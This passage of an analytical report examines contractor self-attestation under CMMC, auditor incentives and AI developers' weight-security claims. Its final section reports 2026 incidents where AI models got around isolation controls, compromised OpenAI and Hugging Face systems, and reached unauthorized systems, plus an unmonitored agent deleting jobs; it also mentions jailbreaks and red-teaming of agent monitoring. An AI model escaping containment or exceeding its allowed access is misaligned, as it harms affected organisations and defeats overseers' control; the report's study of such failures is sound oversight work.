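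Individual companies could differ widely from these averages, since a major missile contractor could expect more attention than a small supplier of brackets. Checks under the new rules also took time to start. PubKGroup reported that, after the first self-assessments were due in November 2020, an official expected Medium assessments to begin in "a couple months".

The government inspects contractors far more often when classified information is involved. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carried out over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Those reviews differ from DIBCAC's assessments, but they show the government can run a much larger inspection program for contractors.

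Contractors' behavior also fits the weak-incentives explanation. In the Inspector General's audits, companies cited financial hardship or relied on physical security, and contracting offices failed to verify compliance. Two contractors added a second login factor only after auditors arrived. Engel wrote that IT staff usually welcomed her firm's findings because they had already suspected the problems but lacked the money and people to fix them. Her clients may not have been typical, since a company that hires an assessor is likely to have staff who are worried.

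Large companies did better, which could reflect either stronger incentives or more resources. In Engel's study, they had implemented nearly 60% of the requirements, compared with 34% at small and midsize companies. Manufacturing Technology Insights reported that DIBCAC's first 16 assessments, all of large contractors, found strong security programs that exceeded the minimum requirements. The two results differ partly because DIBCAC at the time counted a company with a plan of action as compliant, while Engel counted only controls that were fully in place.

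### ILC Dover and the evidence of deceit

A wrong score is deceitful only if the contractor submitted it knowing it was false, or at least not believing it. The $13 million ILC settlement of November 2026 comes closer to showing deceit than a list of missing controls does, because the government alleged that the companies knowingly submitted false claims for payment from 2018 to 2024.

ILC's former director of security brought the case. According to Arnold & Porter, he alleged that he had raised the problems internally and that the company did not deal with them. The government alleged that outside consultants had also warned ILC about the missing controls. If these allegations are true, ILC's managers could not blame the wording of NIST SP 800-171 for their failure to act.

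But ILC Astrospace had posted no score, and the government alleged that ILC Dover had not submitted a proper assessment, so the case is not a clear example of a company inventing a high score. The companies settled without admitting liability. Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" also includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government need not prove that anyone intended to defraud it. A company that kept putting off an expensive repair while billing the government could be liable without having planned a deception.

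Settlements cannot show how common deceit was. Arnold & Porter counted ten since 2021 that involved failures to implement NIST SP 800-171, or about one for every 3,500 companies if 35,000 were in scope. That rate is far too low to serve as an estimate of misconduct, because it leaves out misconduct that nobody discovered or reported and cases the government had not resolved.

Whistleblowers have a financial reason to come forward. ILC's former director of security will receive $2.35 million, and National Law Review's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Signals Continued Commitment to Enforcement Priorities* put the share for a former Honeywell Aerospace employee at $375,823. But whistleblowers also risk their jobs. A five-person company may have nobody besides the owner who understands its network, so reports are more likely to come from companies large enough to employ security staff.

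Settlements can also overstate deceit. Few companies have fought these cases in court, so judges and juries have seldom tested the allegations. A company may settle because it lied, because it was reckless, or because a trial would cost more. Ten days after the ILC announcement, Johnson Controls agreed to pay $5 million to settle a case that two whistleblowers had started, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). The amount does not show why the company settled.

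### Which explanation fits most contractors

Weak incentives are the best explanation for most contractors, though the evidence is too weak to estimate a percentage. They explain why companies left inexpensive controls undone, why some acted when auditors arrived, and why many never learned what the standard required. Misreading probably accounts for many of the individual errors in scores, but a company that expected an assessor would have had good reason to find and correct some of them beforehand. Poor marking of CUI is an exception, because the mistake is the government's and even a careful contractor cannot always correct it. There is good reason to suspect deceit at some companies, but no good evidence that it was typical.

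DIBCAC could test this by comparing three scores it may already have for each High assessment: the score on file, the new self-assessment that the contractor submits beforehand, and the assessors' result. If the score falls in the new self-assessment, when the company knows that assessors are coming, the company could have been more accurate all along. If it falls only in the assessors' result, misreading is more likely, although a determined liar would produce the same pattern. DIBCAC would have to allow for repairs made between the two self-assessments.

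Companies' answers to individual requirements would also help. A company that honestly misread the requirements should sometimes score itself too low, and its mistakes should cluster around obscure terms such as "mobile code". Errors that nearly always favor the company, especially on expensive controls, would point to weak incentives or deceit. To tell those two apart, investigators would need records, such as consultants' reports and internal emails, that show what managers had been told before they submitted the score.

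## What outside assessment fixes and what it leaves

If weak incentives explain most of the wrong scores, mandatory outside assessment addresses the cause. A contractor that had less than a 1% chance of a government assessment in a given year would need a private one every three years. The result would also matter, because under the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), contracting officers will not award or extend a contract that carries a CMMC requirement unless the company has a current passing result. An outsider can also catch honest mistakes that the people who run the network have stopped noticing.

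A contractor that needs a certificate has a reason to look for an assessor who will grant one, so certificates are better than self-assessments only if assessors report what they find.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The contractor hires and pays its C3PAO, but the department relies on the result. A C3PAO that fails a client may lose it to a competitor, and one with a reputation for leniency may gain clients. Even without a bribe, an assessor who wants to be hired again might accept a vague answer about who reviews the activity logs.

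Several rules limit this conflict. According to the eCFR, C3PAOs must follow the Cyber AB's policies on conflicts of interest and ethics, and their assessors must pass a background investigation. C3PAOs must also comply with ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, within 27 months of authorization.

To protect their independence, assessors may not advise the companies they assess. ExecutiveGov reported that the contractor IntelliGenesis therefore had to pay a separate consultant to answer its technical questions.

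Advisers and assessors still come from the same pool of people. According to the eCFR, a CMMC Certified Professional can advise contractors and also serve on assessment teams, where a certified assessor makes the final decisions. People who have built compliant networks may be good at examining them. But an assessor could go easy on a consultant's client, hoping the consultant will recommend the assessor's C3PAO to others.

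The Cyber AB also has a conflict of interest. Its contract with the department is unpaid, and it collects application and activation fees from C3PAOs, so it loses a paying member whenever it expels one. In Nextgov's *DOD’s Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021), a critic objected that the Cyber AB's board members could sell CMMC consulting. A contractor in a dispute with its C3PAO could then hire a board member with power over that C3PAO. The board responded that its members were committed to ethical conduct. The current regulation, in the eCFR, applies the conflict-of-interest policies to the accreditation body too, but gives that body the final decision on appeals.

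### How the department vetted the assessors

DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) examined how a company becomes a C3PAO. A candidate must meet 12 requirements, including background checks, insurance and an assessment of its own network by DIBCAC. The auditors reviewed 11 of the 48 C3PAOs that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023.

The Cyber AB could not produce a signed agreement and code of conduct for two of the 11 C3PAOs. Its chief executive thought the documents might have gone missing during a move to a new computer system. The auditors noted that without them, the Cyber AB could not expel a C3PAO for breaking the code.

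For four assessment firms, the Cyber AB had not verified that the person in charge of quality control was certified. Its chief executive said the Cyber AB did not think that person needed technical skills. The Defense Department had told the Cyber AB about the certification requirement but had never put it in writing.

The third problem affected all 11 C3PAOs. The Cyber AB had not adequately checked that each one had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. When a company said these people were on its staff, the Cyber AB asked for their work email addresses and accepted any that matched the company's usual format, which is evidence that would prove little in a contractor's CMMC assessment.

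These are failures of record-keeping and verification. The auditors did not show that any unqualified person had assessed a contractor, and they finished before the CMMC program took effect in December 2024, so they could not test how accurately C3PAOs judge contractors under it.

During the same audit, the auditors accompanied government assessors from DIBCAC to three companies that wanted to become C3PAOs. A candidate fails if it misses one of the 110 requirements. The auditors agreed with every DIBCAC conclusion at one company and with all but one at each of the other two. Both disagreements were about a requirement to disable accounts after a set period of inactivity.

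One of these companies had only two employees and had not set a period after which to disable accounts. DIBCAC's assessors reasoned that it would probably never need to disable either account, so the company met the intent of the requirement. The other company disabled individual accounts after 90 days but had no process for group accounts, which several people share. The auditors concluded that both companies should have failed. DCMA, DIBCAC's parent agency, conceded the first case. It argued that the second company's cloud service did not allow group accounts, and the auditors asked for proof.

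The issue was small, but DIBCAC gave a company the benefit of the doubt on a requirement the company had not met, even though DIBCAC had no fee to lose. Changing how assessors are paid will not remove this kind of error.

DIBCAC did stop other candidates. It judged a fourth company unready for assessment because the company had misinterpreted the CMMC requirements, and it found 23 unmet requirements at a fifth, which it assessed in December 2022. If companies that wanted to assess other companies' networks could misread the standard this badly, machine shops plausibly did too.

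The Inspector General made ten recommendations and still considered five unresolved when the report came out. The main one was for the department to set up its own quality assurance for the whole authorization process. The acting chief information officer responded that the Cyber AB had to comply with ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. But the department did not yet require that compliance. The Cyber AB had missed the original deadline of April 2023, and the department had since moved it to December 2026 at the earliest.

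The department also said every C3PAO would need reauthorization before starting assessments under the revised program, and that reauthorization would include checking its quality control staff. In April 2026, DoD OIG still listed the recommendation on those checks as open, possibly only because the department had not yet supplied the documents to close it.

GAO's March 2026 report does not give a pass rate for contractors, and a pass rate would be hard to interpret. Companies hire consultants and wait to be assessed until they think they are ready, so a high rate could come from good preparation or from lenient assessors. Someone would have to recheck a sample of certified companies to tell which.

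### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran this kind of check on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator.

The system had reasonable safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. The regulator also punished polluters. In the year before the study it had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten, so factories had good reason to want a clean report.

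Auditors reported that 93% of the factories under the existing system were within the legal limit for particles in smoke. When independent engineers measured the same smokestacks, 59% of their readings were above the limit. Auditors placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. About 44% of the engineers' readings exceeded the limits, so auditors reported roughly two out of three violations as compliant.

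Audit prices were also suspiciously low. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, roughly $480, but the measurements for a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed system for two years, with four changes:

- the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random;
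- the auditor received a flat fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the work;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the result held when the researchers compared each of these auditors' reports across the two systems, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people. Pollution also fell at the factories under the reform, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

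The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They combined them because an auditor who is paid more, but whose measurements are never repeated, can keep the money and invent the readings. And if factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checking. Some evidence from outside the randomized comparison suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

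CMMC resembles the old Gujarat system in the ways that mattered there. The company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor and loses business if the result is bad, and the main protections are certification, a code of conduct and the threat of expulsion. But C3PAOs must also pass a demanding assessment, which may deter firms that only want to sell approval without doing the checks. CMMC results are also harder to check than pollution readings, because an engineer can repeat a measurement, while two honest assessors may disagree about whether a policy is detailed enough.

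The experiment by Duflo and colleagues shows that a code of conduct and the threat of decertification may achieve very little when the client pays the auditor. It also shows that private auditors can do much better under different incentives, which is a reason to change how CMMC works before giving up on private assessment. The researchers warned that their findings might not apply to other sectors, so their 29% figure should not be used as an estimate of the share of CMMC certificates that are false.

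Repeat checks would be the easiest measure for the department to adopt. Federal regulations already allow DIBCAC to assess a contractor when the CMMC program office asks. Rechecking 20% of the roughly 2,000 companies that had earned certificates by the summer of 2026 would take about 400 assessments, more than the 310 the department planned for a whole year in 2020. But assessors could test just a dozen of the 110 requirements, drawn from those contractors most often fail, such as multifactor authentication. They could also wait to choose the companies until the C3PAOs had filed their results.

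Randomly assigning C3PAOs to contractors would be harder because C3PAOs charge different prices and know different industries. A contractor could still receive a random shortlist of three and choose one. The department could also collect C3PAOs' prices and start by examining any that seem too low to cover the cost of the work.

### What the cost figures include

Published figures for the cost of CMMC run from about $4,000 to almost $600,000, mainly because they measure different things.

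| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $4,042 | The department's lowest estimate for an assessment, a larger company's Level 1 self-assessment |
| $117,768 | The department's highest estimate for any type of assessment |
| Just under $200,000 | A quote to the five-person company SmartCert for preparation, the Level 2 assessment and repairs |
| $388,600 | The SBA's estimate of total compliance costs for a small firm that may assess itself |
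| $593,800 | The SBA's estimate of total compliance costs for a small firm that needs a C3PAO |

The department left the security controls themselves out of its CMMC cost estimate. Its reason, quoted by DefenseScoop, was that companies should already have paid for them under earlier rules. This is a fair way to work out what CMMC adds, but it doesn't much help a company that is considering its first defense contract and hasn't paid for any controls yet.

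SBA (2026) included total compliance costs, but its announcement doesn't break them down into equipment, staff, consultants and the assessor. It gives one estimate for firms that assess themselves and a higher one for firms that use an outside assessor. If the two estimates describe otherwise similar firms, self-assessment would save a small firm about $205,000, roughly a third of the total, and the firm would still face the other two-thirds.

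That $205,000 is still much more than the department's highest estimate for an assessment. Preparation may account for some of the difference. Besides hiring its consultant, IntelliGenesis processed 50 documents for its certification, according to ExecutiveGov. Or the SBA may have assumed that firms needing a C3PAO have larger networks to secure.

Even the department's figure is expensive for a very small company. A certificate lasts three years, so $117,768 comes to about $39,000 a year. That is nearly $8,000 per employee at a five-person company and less than $80 at a 500-person one. A tiny firm will probably pay less than the maximum because it has less to assess, but it cannot reduce the cost in proportion to its staff.

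Invoices would be better evidence than any of these estimates. The SBA Office of Advocacy invited small businesses to a meeting in March 2026 to report what certification had cost them (*Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, 2026). The Department of War could ask every certified company for the same information, with the cost of meeting the standard listed separately from the cost of proving it.

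### Whether there are enough assessors

GAO reported that by December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorized 92 C3PAOs, and another 28 organizations were at a late stage of authorization. Of the 633 certified assessors, only 290 had qualified as lead assessors, which requires at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing.

The SBA argued that about 100 assessment organizations (C3PAOs) could not serve more than 120,000 small businesses. The 120,000 figure overstates the demand for C3PAOs because it includes firms that could assess themselves. The paperwork estimate discussed earlier suggests that about 35,000 companies submit NIST SP 800-171 scores. The table shows the yearly workload for both totals and for one in between, assuming every company needs a C3PAO assessment once every three years.

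| Companies needing a certificate | Assessments a year | Per C3PAO, with 100 C3PAOs | Per lead assessor, with 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 11,700 | 117 | 40 |
| 80,000 | 26,700 | 267 | 92 |
| 120,000 | 40,000 | 400 | 138 |

A typical DIBCAC visit took a working week. If a C3PAO's assessment takes as long and needs one lead assessor throughout, 40 assessments a year would nearly fill that assessor's schedule, and 92 would be impossible. On these assumptions, the workforce of December 2025 could just about have handled the lowest estimate but would have fallen far short of the other two.

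But by the summer of 2026 the Cyber AB counted over 1,100 assessors, up from 633 about eight months earlier. The department had also planned to introduce the requirements over three years, so demand for assessments would not have arrived all at once. There would probably have been long waits at times, but the SBA's comparison of 100 organizations with 120,000 firms overstates the likely shortage.

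GAO mainly criticized the department for having no plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they had not assessed such risks because they were outside the department's control, and that they could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. A waiver lets a contract go ahead without adding assessors, and GAO warned that frequent use could defeat the purpose of the program. Under the department's guidance, waivers would also not be appropriate for work that only companies cleared for classified information can do. The department agreed to document the risks and plan for them.

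The Defense Department's own staff were not ready either. Program officials wanted about 113,000 acquisition employees to take an introductory CMMC course within a year of the program's start. By September 2025, two months before the start, 267 had completed it. These employees decide which contracts need which level of certification, so their mistakes can impose unneeded requirements on a company that has no controlled unclassified information (CUI) or exempt one that does.

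The suspension has turned the expected shortage of assessors into a possible surplus. More than 110 C3PAOs now must compete for companies that seek certificates voluntarily or because a prime contractor insists. If some cut their prices or try harder to please clients, assessments could become less reliable while the department is deciding whether to require them again.

### Whether a compliant company is safe

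Davies makes a more basic objection to CMMC, arguing that a certificate covers only one moment and gives the department little information about the systems that run a factory. If she is right, CMMC would give the department little protection even if every assessor were honest.

Her point about timing is partly right. New software flaws appear all the time, so a network fully patched in March can be vulnerable in April. Between assessments, the department has only the company's annual affirmation, which is also self-attested.

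However, many of the requirements concern habits that leave records. An assessor can look at six months of vulnerability scans and see whether the company fixed what it found. In the 2019 audit, for instance, Contractor G's scans clearly showed that it was slow to fix vulnerabilities. A company can drop good habits after the assessor leaves, but it is less likely to if it knows DIBCAC might come back unannounced.

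The objection about factories is harder to answer. NIST SP 800-171 is about keeping information confidential, not keeping machines running. If criminals lock the computers that schedule a company's production and demand a ransom, the company may miss its deliveries for weeks even if nobody has stolen a drawing. DoD OIG mentions a December 2023 attack of this type, in which attackers blocked access to a Navy contractor's system and asked for money to restore it.

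The scoring method's exceptions for specialized manufacturing equipment add to the problem. They are sensible, since a company might otherwise have to scrap a working machine, but they mean that two companies with scores of 110 can have very different security on their factory floors.

Davies's argument is therefore a reason to add requirements for production systems and check companies more often, not to rely on self-assessment. A company's own score has the same gaps as a certificate and is less likely to be accurate.

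The controls that contractors most often lacked block some ordinary attacks. An attacker might send an employee a fake login page and collect her password. He can then log in as her from anywhere, unless the company also requires a second factor. If that fails, he might look for a server with a known flaw, which prompt patching would have fixed. If he gets in, limits on each user's access reduce what he can reach, and someone reviewing the activity logs may notice him.

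It is harder to show that compliance would have prevented a particular breach. The 2025 audit's other example is an April 2023 attack on a second Navy contractor, in which the attackers took the names and social security numbers of more than 16,000 people. The auditors cite both attacks to show that contractors are targets. They do not identify the controls that either company lacked, so neither case is evidence that a score of 110 would have kept the attackers out.

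The 110 requirements were not designed to be enough against the most capable attackers. NIST wrote a separate publication, SP 800-172, with 35 enhanced requirements for what it calls the advanced persistent threat, meaning skilled, well-funded attackers, often working for governments, who may spend months getting into one network and then stay hidden. According to GAO, these enhanced requirements supplement the basic standard and are the source of the extra requirements at Level 3.

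A company could meet all 110 requirements and still lose its drawings to an intelligence service. The service might use a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched. It might also break into a supplier that the company trusts, or recruit an employee who has a valid password and second factor.

US intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that state-backed hackers were targeting defense companies for sensitive information, according to GAO. Most contractors that hold CUI would need only Level 2, so the department has accepted some risk that a determined state will get in. Basic controls still help because they close off the easy routes and force even skilled attackers to take more time and use better tools. Level 2 is therefore worth having, but a certificate does not guarantee that China or Russia cannot get the drawings.

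The department could measure how much protection a high score gives by comparing contractors' SPRS scores with the cyber incidents they have to report. But companies can report only the intrusions they notice, so one that reviews its logs could appear to suffer more attacks than one that does not. Self-assessed scores would make the comparison even less reliable, so the department would do better to use scores from DIBCAC.

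Scans from outside would avoid the problem with logs. The National Security Agency offers defense contractors free scans of the internet-facing parts of their networks, and a service that imitates an attacker to find weaknesses inside. According to GAO, more than 1,300 participants used the scans in August 2025 and more than 500 used the simulated attacks. If companies with high verified scores had fewer serious weaknesses than others, that would be good evidence that the standard helps. If they had just as many, the department would have a reason to change the standard before spending more on certifying companies. The companies that signed up may be more careful than most, so the department would also need to scan some that had not volunteered.

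## What AI developers claim about their security and who checks it

Developers of advanced AI models also attest to their own security. They most need to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. While a model runs only on computers the developer controls, the developer can block dangerous requests, cut off an abusive customer or repair a failed safeguard. Someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, remove the safeguards and give copies to anyone.

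### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND, offers the nearest thing to a common scale. It grades a developer's defenses by the strongest attacker those defenses would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
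| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

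The same intelligence service could appear in either of the last two rows, depending on how much it wants the weights. Insiders appear as early as SL3 because an employee is already past many of the defenses that would stop an outsider.

The report identified 38 ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote it. The report also estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. A developer therefore can't reach a security level by being strong in only one area. A developer whose network could keep out a state agency would not be at SL4 if a single administrator could carry the weights out on a drive.

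Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would require help from the national security community. A group has since drafted the first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. RAND does not certify anyone, so a developer that mentions one of these levels is either stating an aim or assessing itself.

### What the developers say

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it had developed a program to protect the weights of its ASL-3 models "against most non-state attackers", including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is Anthropic's own name for a set of protections and is different from RAND's SL3.

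Anthropic's ASL-3 claim excludes states that can combine software flaws nobody else knows about. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as any insiders who have standing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. An engineer with no hacking skill could meet that definition. RAND's SL3 requires protection against insiders, so a developer could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

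Anthropic has some defenses against its own staff. One of the ten controls it lists requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. Others limit which software can run on employees' devices, which devices can connect, and how fast data can leave sensitive parts of the network.

Suppose a criminal sends an Anthropic engineer a link to a fake login page. Anthropic's staff log in with a physical security key that works only on the real site, so the fake page should get nothing useful. If the criminal steals the engineer's credentials another way, the system should reject requests from outside approved network locations. Privileged cloud sessions also expire after an hour. A criminal who gets past these controls still has to copy an enormous file without anyone noticing.

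How much the last control helps depends on the transfer rate it allows, which Anthropic did not give. At 10 megabits per second, copying two terabytes would take more than 18 days, which leaves plenty of time to catch the thief. At one gigabit per second it would take about four and a half hours.

For the other controls too, the list describes what kinds of protection exist but not how many people can approve access, how many exceptions there are, or what happened when someone tried to break in. Anthropic also said it had "attempted to broadly align" its program with general security standards such as ISO 27001, which is a much weaker claim than saying an outsider had tested the protection of the weights.

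Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the report excluded the same attackers as before, and Anthropic said no frontier developer, itself included, could currently withstand them. Anthropic again listed ten controls but redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. It had good reason to do so, since a list of weak points would help a thief, but readers who don't know which controls have caveats cannot fully trust any of the ten.

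The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels. It recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are recommendations for models with particular abilities, not a claim that Google's systems would withstand an attack by a state agency today.

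The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for stronger security controls once a model reached "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. An internal Safety Advisory Group judged whether the safeguards were sufficient and advised OpenAI's leadership, which made the decision. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also decide for themselves whether they have met their standards.

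### The change to ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the standard as combining deployment measures, which make models harder to use for catastrophic harm, with security measures, which protect the model weights.

Eight days earlier, on 14 May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect with an amended footnote that narrowed what the security half covered. Previously, the only insiders the standard excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning roughly an employee working for a capable foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

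In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argued that insider theft mattered little to either of the two dangers the standard addressed. For chemical and biological weapons, the worry was that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards. This was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For AI that automates research, the worry was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

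Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected at the time that Anthropic had quietly weakened its own requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

One weakness in Anthropic's argument about weapons is that a single employee who posted the weights online would give the model, without safeguards, to everyone with the hardware to run it. The company couldn't recall a file that thousands of people had downloaded, whereas it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic may still be right that such a theft is unlikely enough to set aside, but it did not publish an estimate of the probability.

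The timing is harder to defend, because nothing in the argument was new in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had taken effect only six weeks before, and the company could have narrowed the footnote then. Anthropic disclosed the change, which its policy page calls a "minor revision" (Anthropic, 2026). But it has not shown whether its security would have met the old wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting a badly drafted standard or changing the standard so that a claim it was about to make would hold.

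### What Anthropic's policy requires in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's own security plan is fairly modest. The company says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It plans protections at least as strong for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it also plans ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logging of its AI development.

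"RAND SL4" appears only in the column of recommendations for the industry, as the security level that the last two kinds of model would probably need. Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that paused to meet them could fall behind while careless ones continued. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

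The earlier policy committed Anthropic to strengthening its safeguards as its models improved, regardless of what competitors did. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. The research organization GovAI was more forgiving in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments nobody will keep, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

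Both can be right. A promise to reach SL4 would mean little if Anthropic had no way to keep it. But if the company can replace a commitment whenever it becomes too hard to meet, customers and governments should treat its security policy as a statement of current intentions.

GovAI also noted that the new documents "still largely rely on self-reporting". Under the policy, Anthropic's experts write the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, receive it afterwards. At least 200 employees see the full version and can anonymously report problems, including any false statements they notice.

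An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review, but it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the policy says they should not depend entirely on work from it and similar companies. The policy doesn't say who pays them. They receive a nearly complete copy of the report and publish their comments, normally within 30 days.

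These are sensible protections against a lenient review. The policy asks for reviewers who know how to evaluate dangerous AI capabilities, but it does not require expertise in computer security. Their task is to judge the report's reasoning, which they could do well without testing whether the two-person rule works. Anthropic will also commission a roughly annual check on whether it has followed its procedures, but the policy says this check will not examine substantive outcomes.

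METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says it drew on five passages redacted from the public version and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. According to the security blog, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This tested a control directly, but it did not test whether an intruder could steal the model weights.

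### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached systems that should have been inaccessible to them. These were failures of containment, and neither company reported a theft of model weights.

The OpenAI incident took place in July, during internal tests of how well the company's models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

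CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behavior behind the Hugging Face breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI had not applied those guardrails where it was testing some of its most dangerous capabilities.

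OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not want. The security failure is just as serious, because isolation is meant to contain models that misbehave.

After OpenAI disclosed its cases, Anthropic found its own, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

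Rep. Casar of Texas pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair criticism of how Anthropic monitored its tests, and the company conceded that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

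Anthropic said its internal security was not a contributing factor. This seems right for the July incidents, because the models did not have to break out of anything and the open connection was on a partner's system. A mistake in a partner's test environment is weak evidence of how hard it would be to break into Anthropic and copy the weights. The OpenAI case is more relevant, because models there got into the company's own research infrastructure.

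The same post reveals more about weight security in its description of work that began before the incidents. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team decided the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

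These are good measures, and most of them probably made theft harder. They also came less than two months after the February Risk Report described the company's weight security. That does not mean anything in the report was false. It listed isolated networks and limits on data transfer, and a company can have both while also having too many accounts and leaving outbound connections open on some clusters. But someone reading the ten controls in February could not have known that much basic hardening still had to be done.

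The August Risk Report disclosed a more direct failure of a claimed safeguard. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it introduced classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from that month until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from contractors. According to the security blog, this involved about 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors that employed them. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged.

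Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The gap was in the deployment part of ASL-3, so it isn't evidence that the weights were exposed. It shows that a developer can announce a safeguard in good faith and be wrong about its coverage for eleven months without anyone noticing. Anthropic deserves some credit for finding and publishing the error, and a company that discloses its mistakes will look worse than one that doesn't disclose them.

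Another case in the report involved AI agents working without monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm this, because there is no monitoring record.

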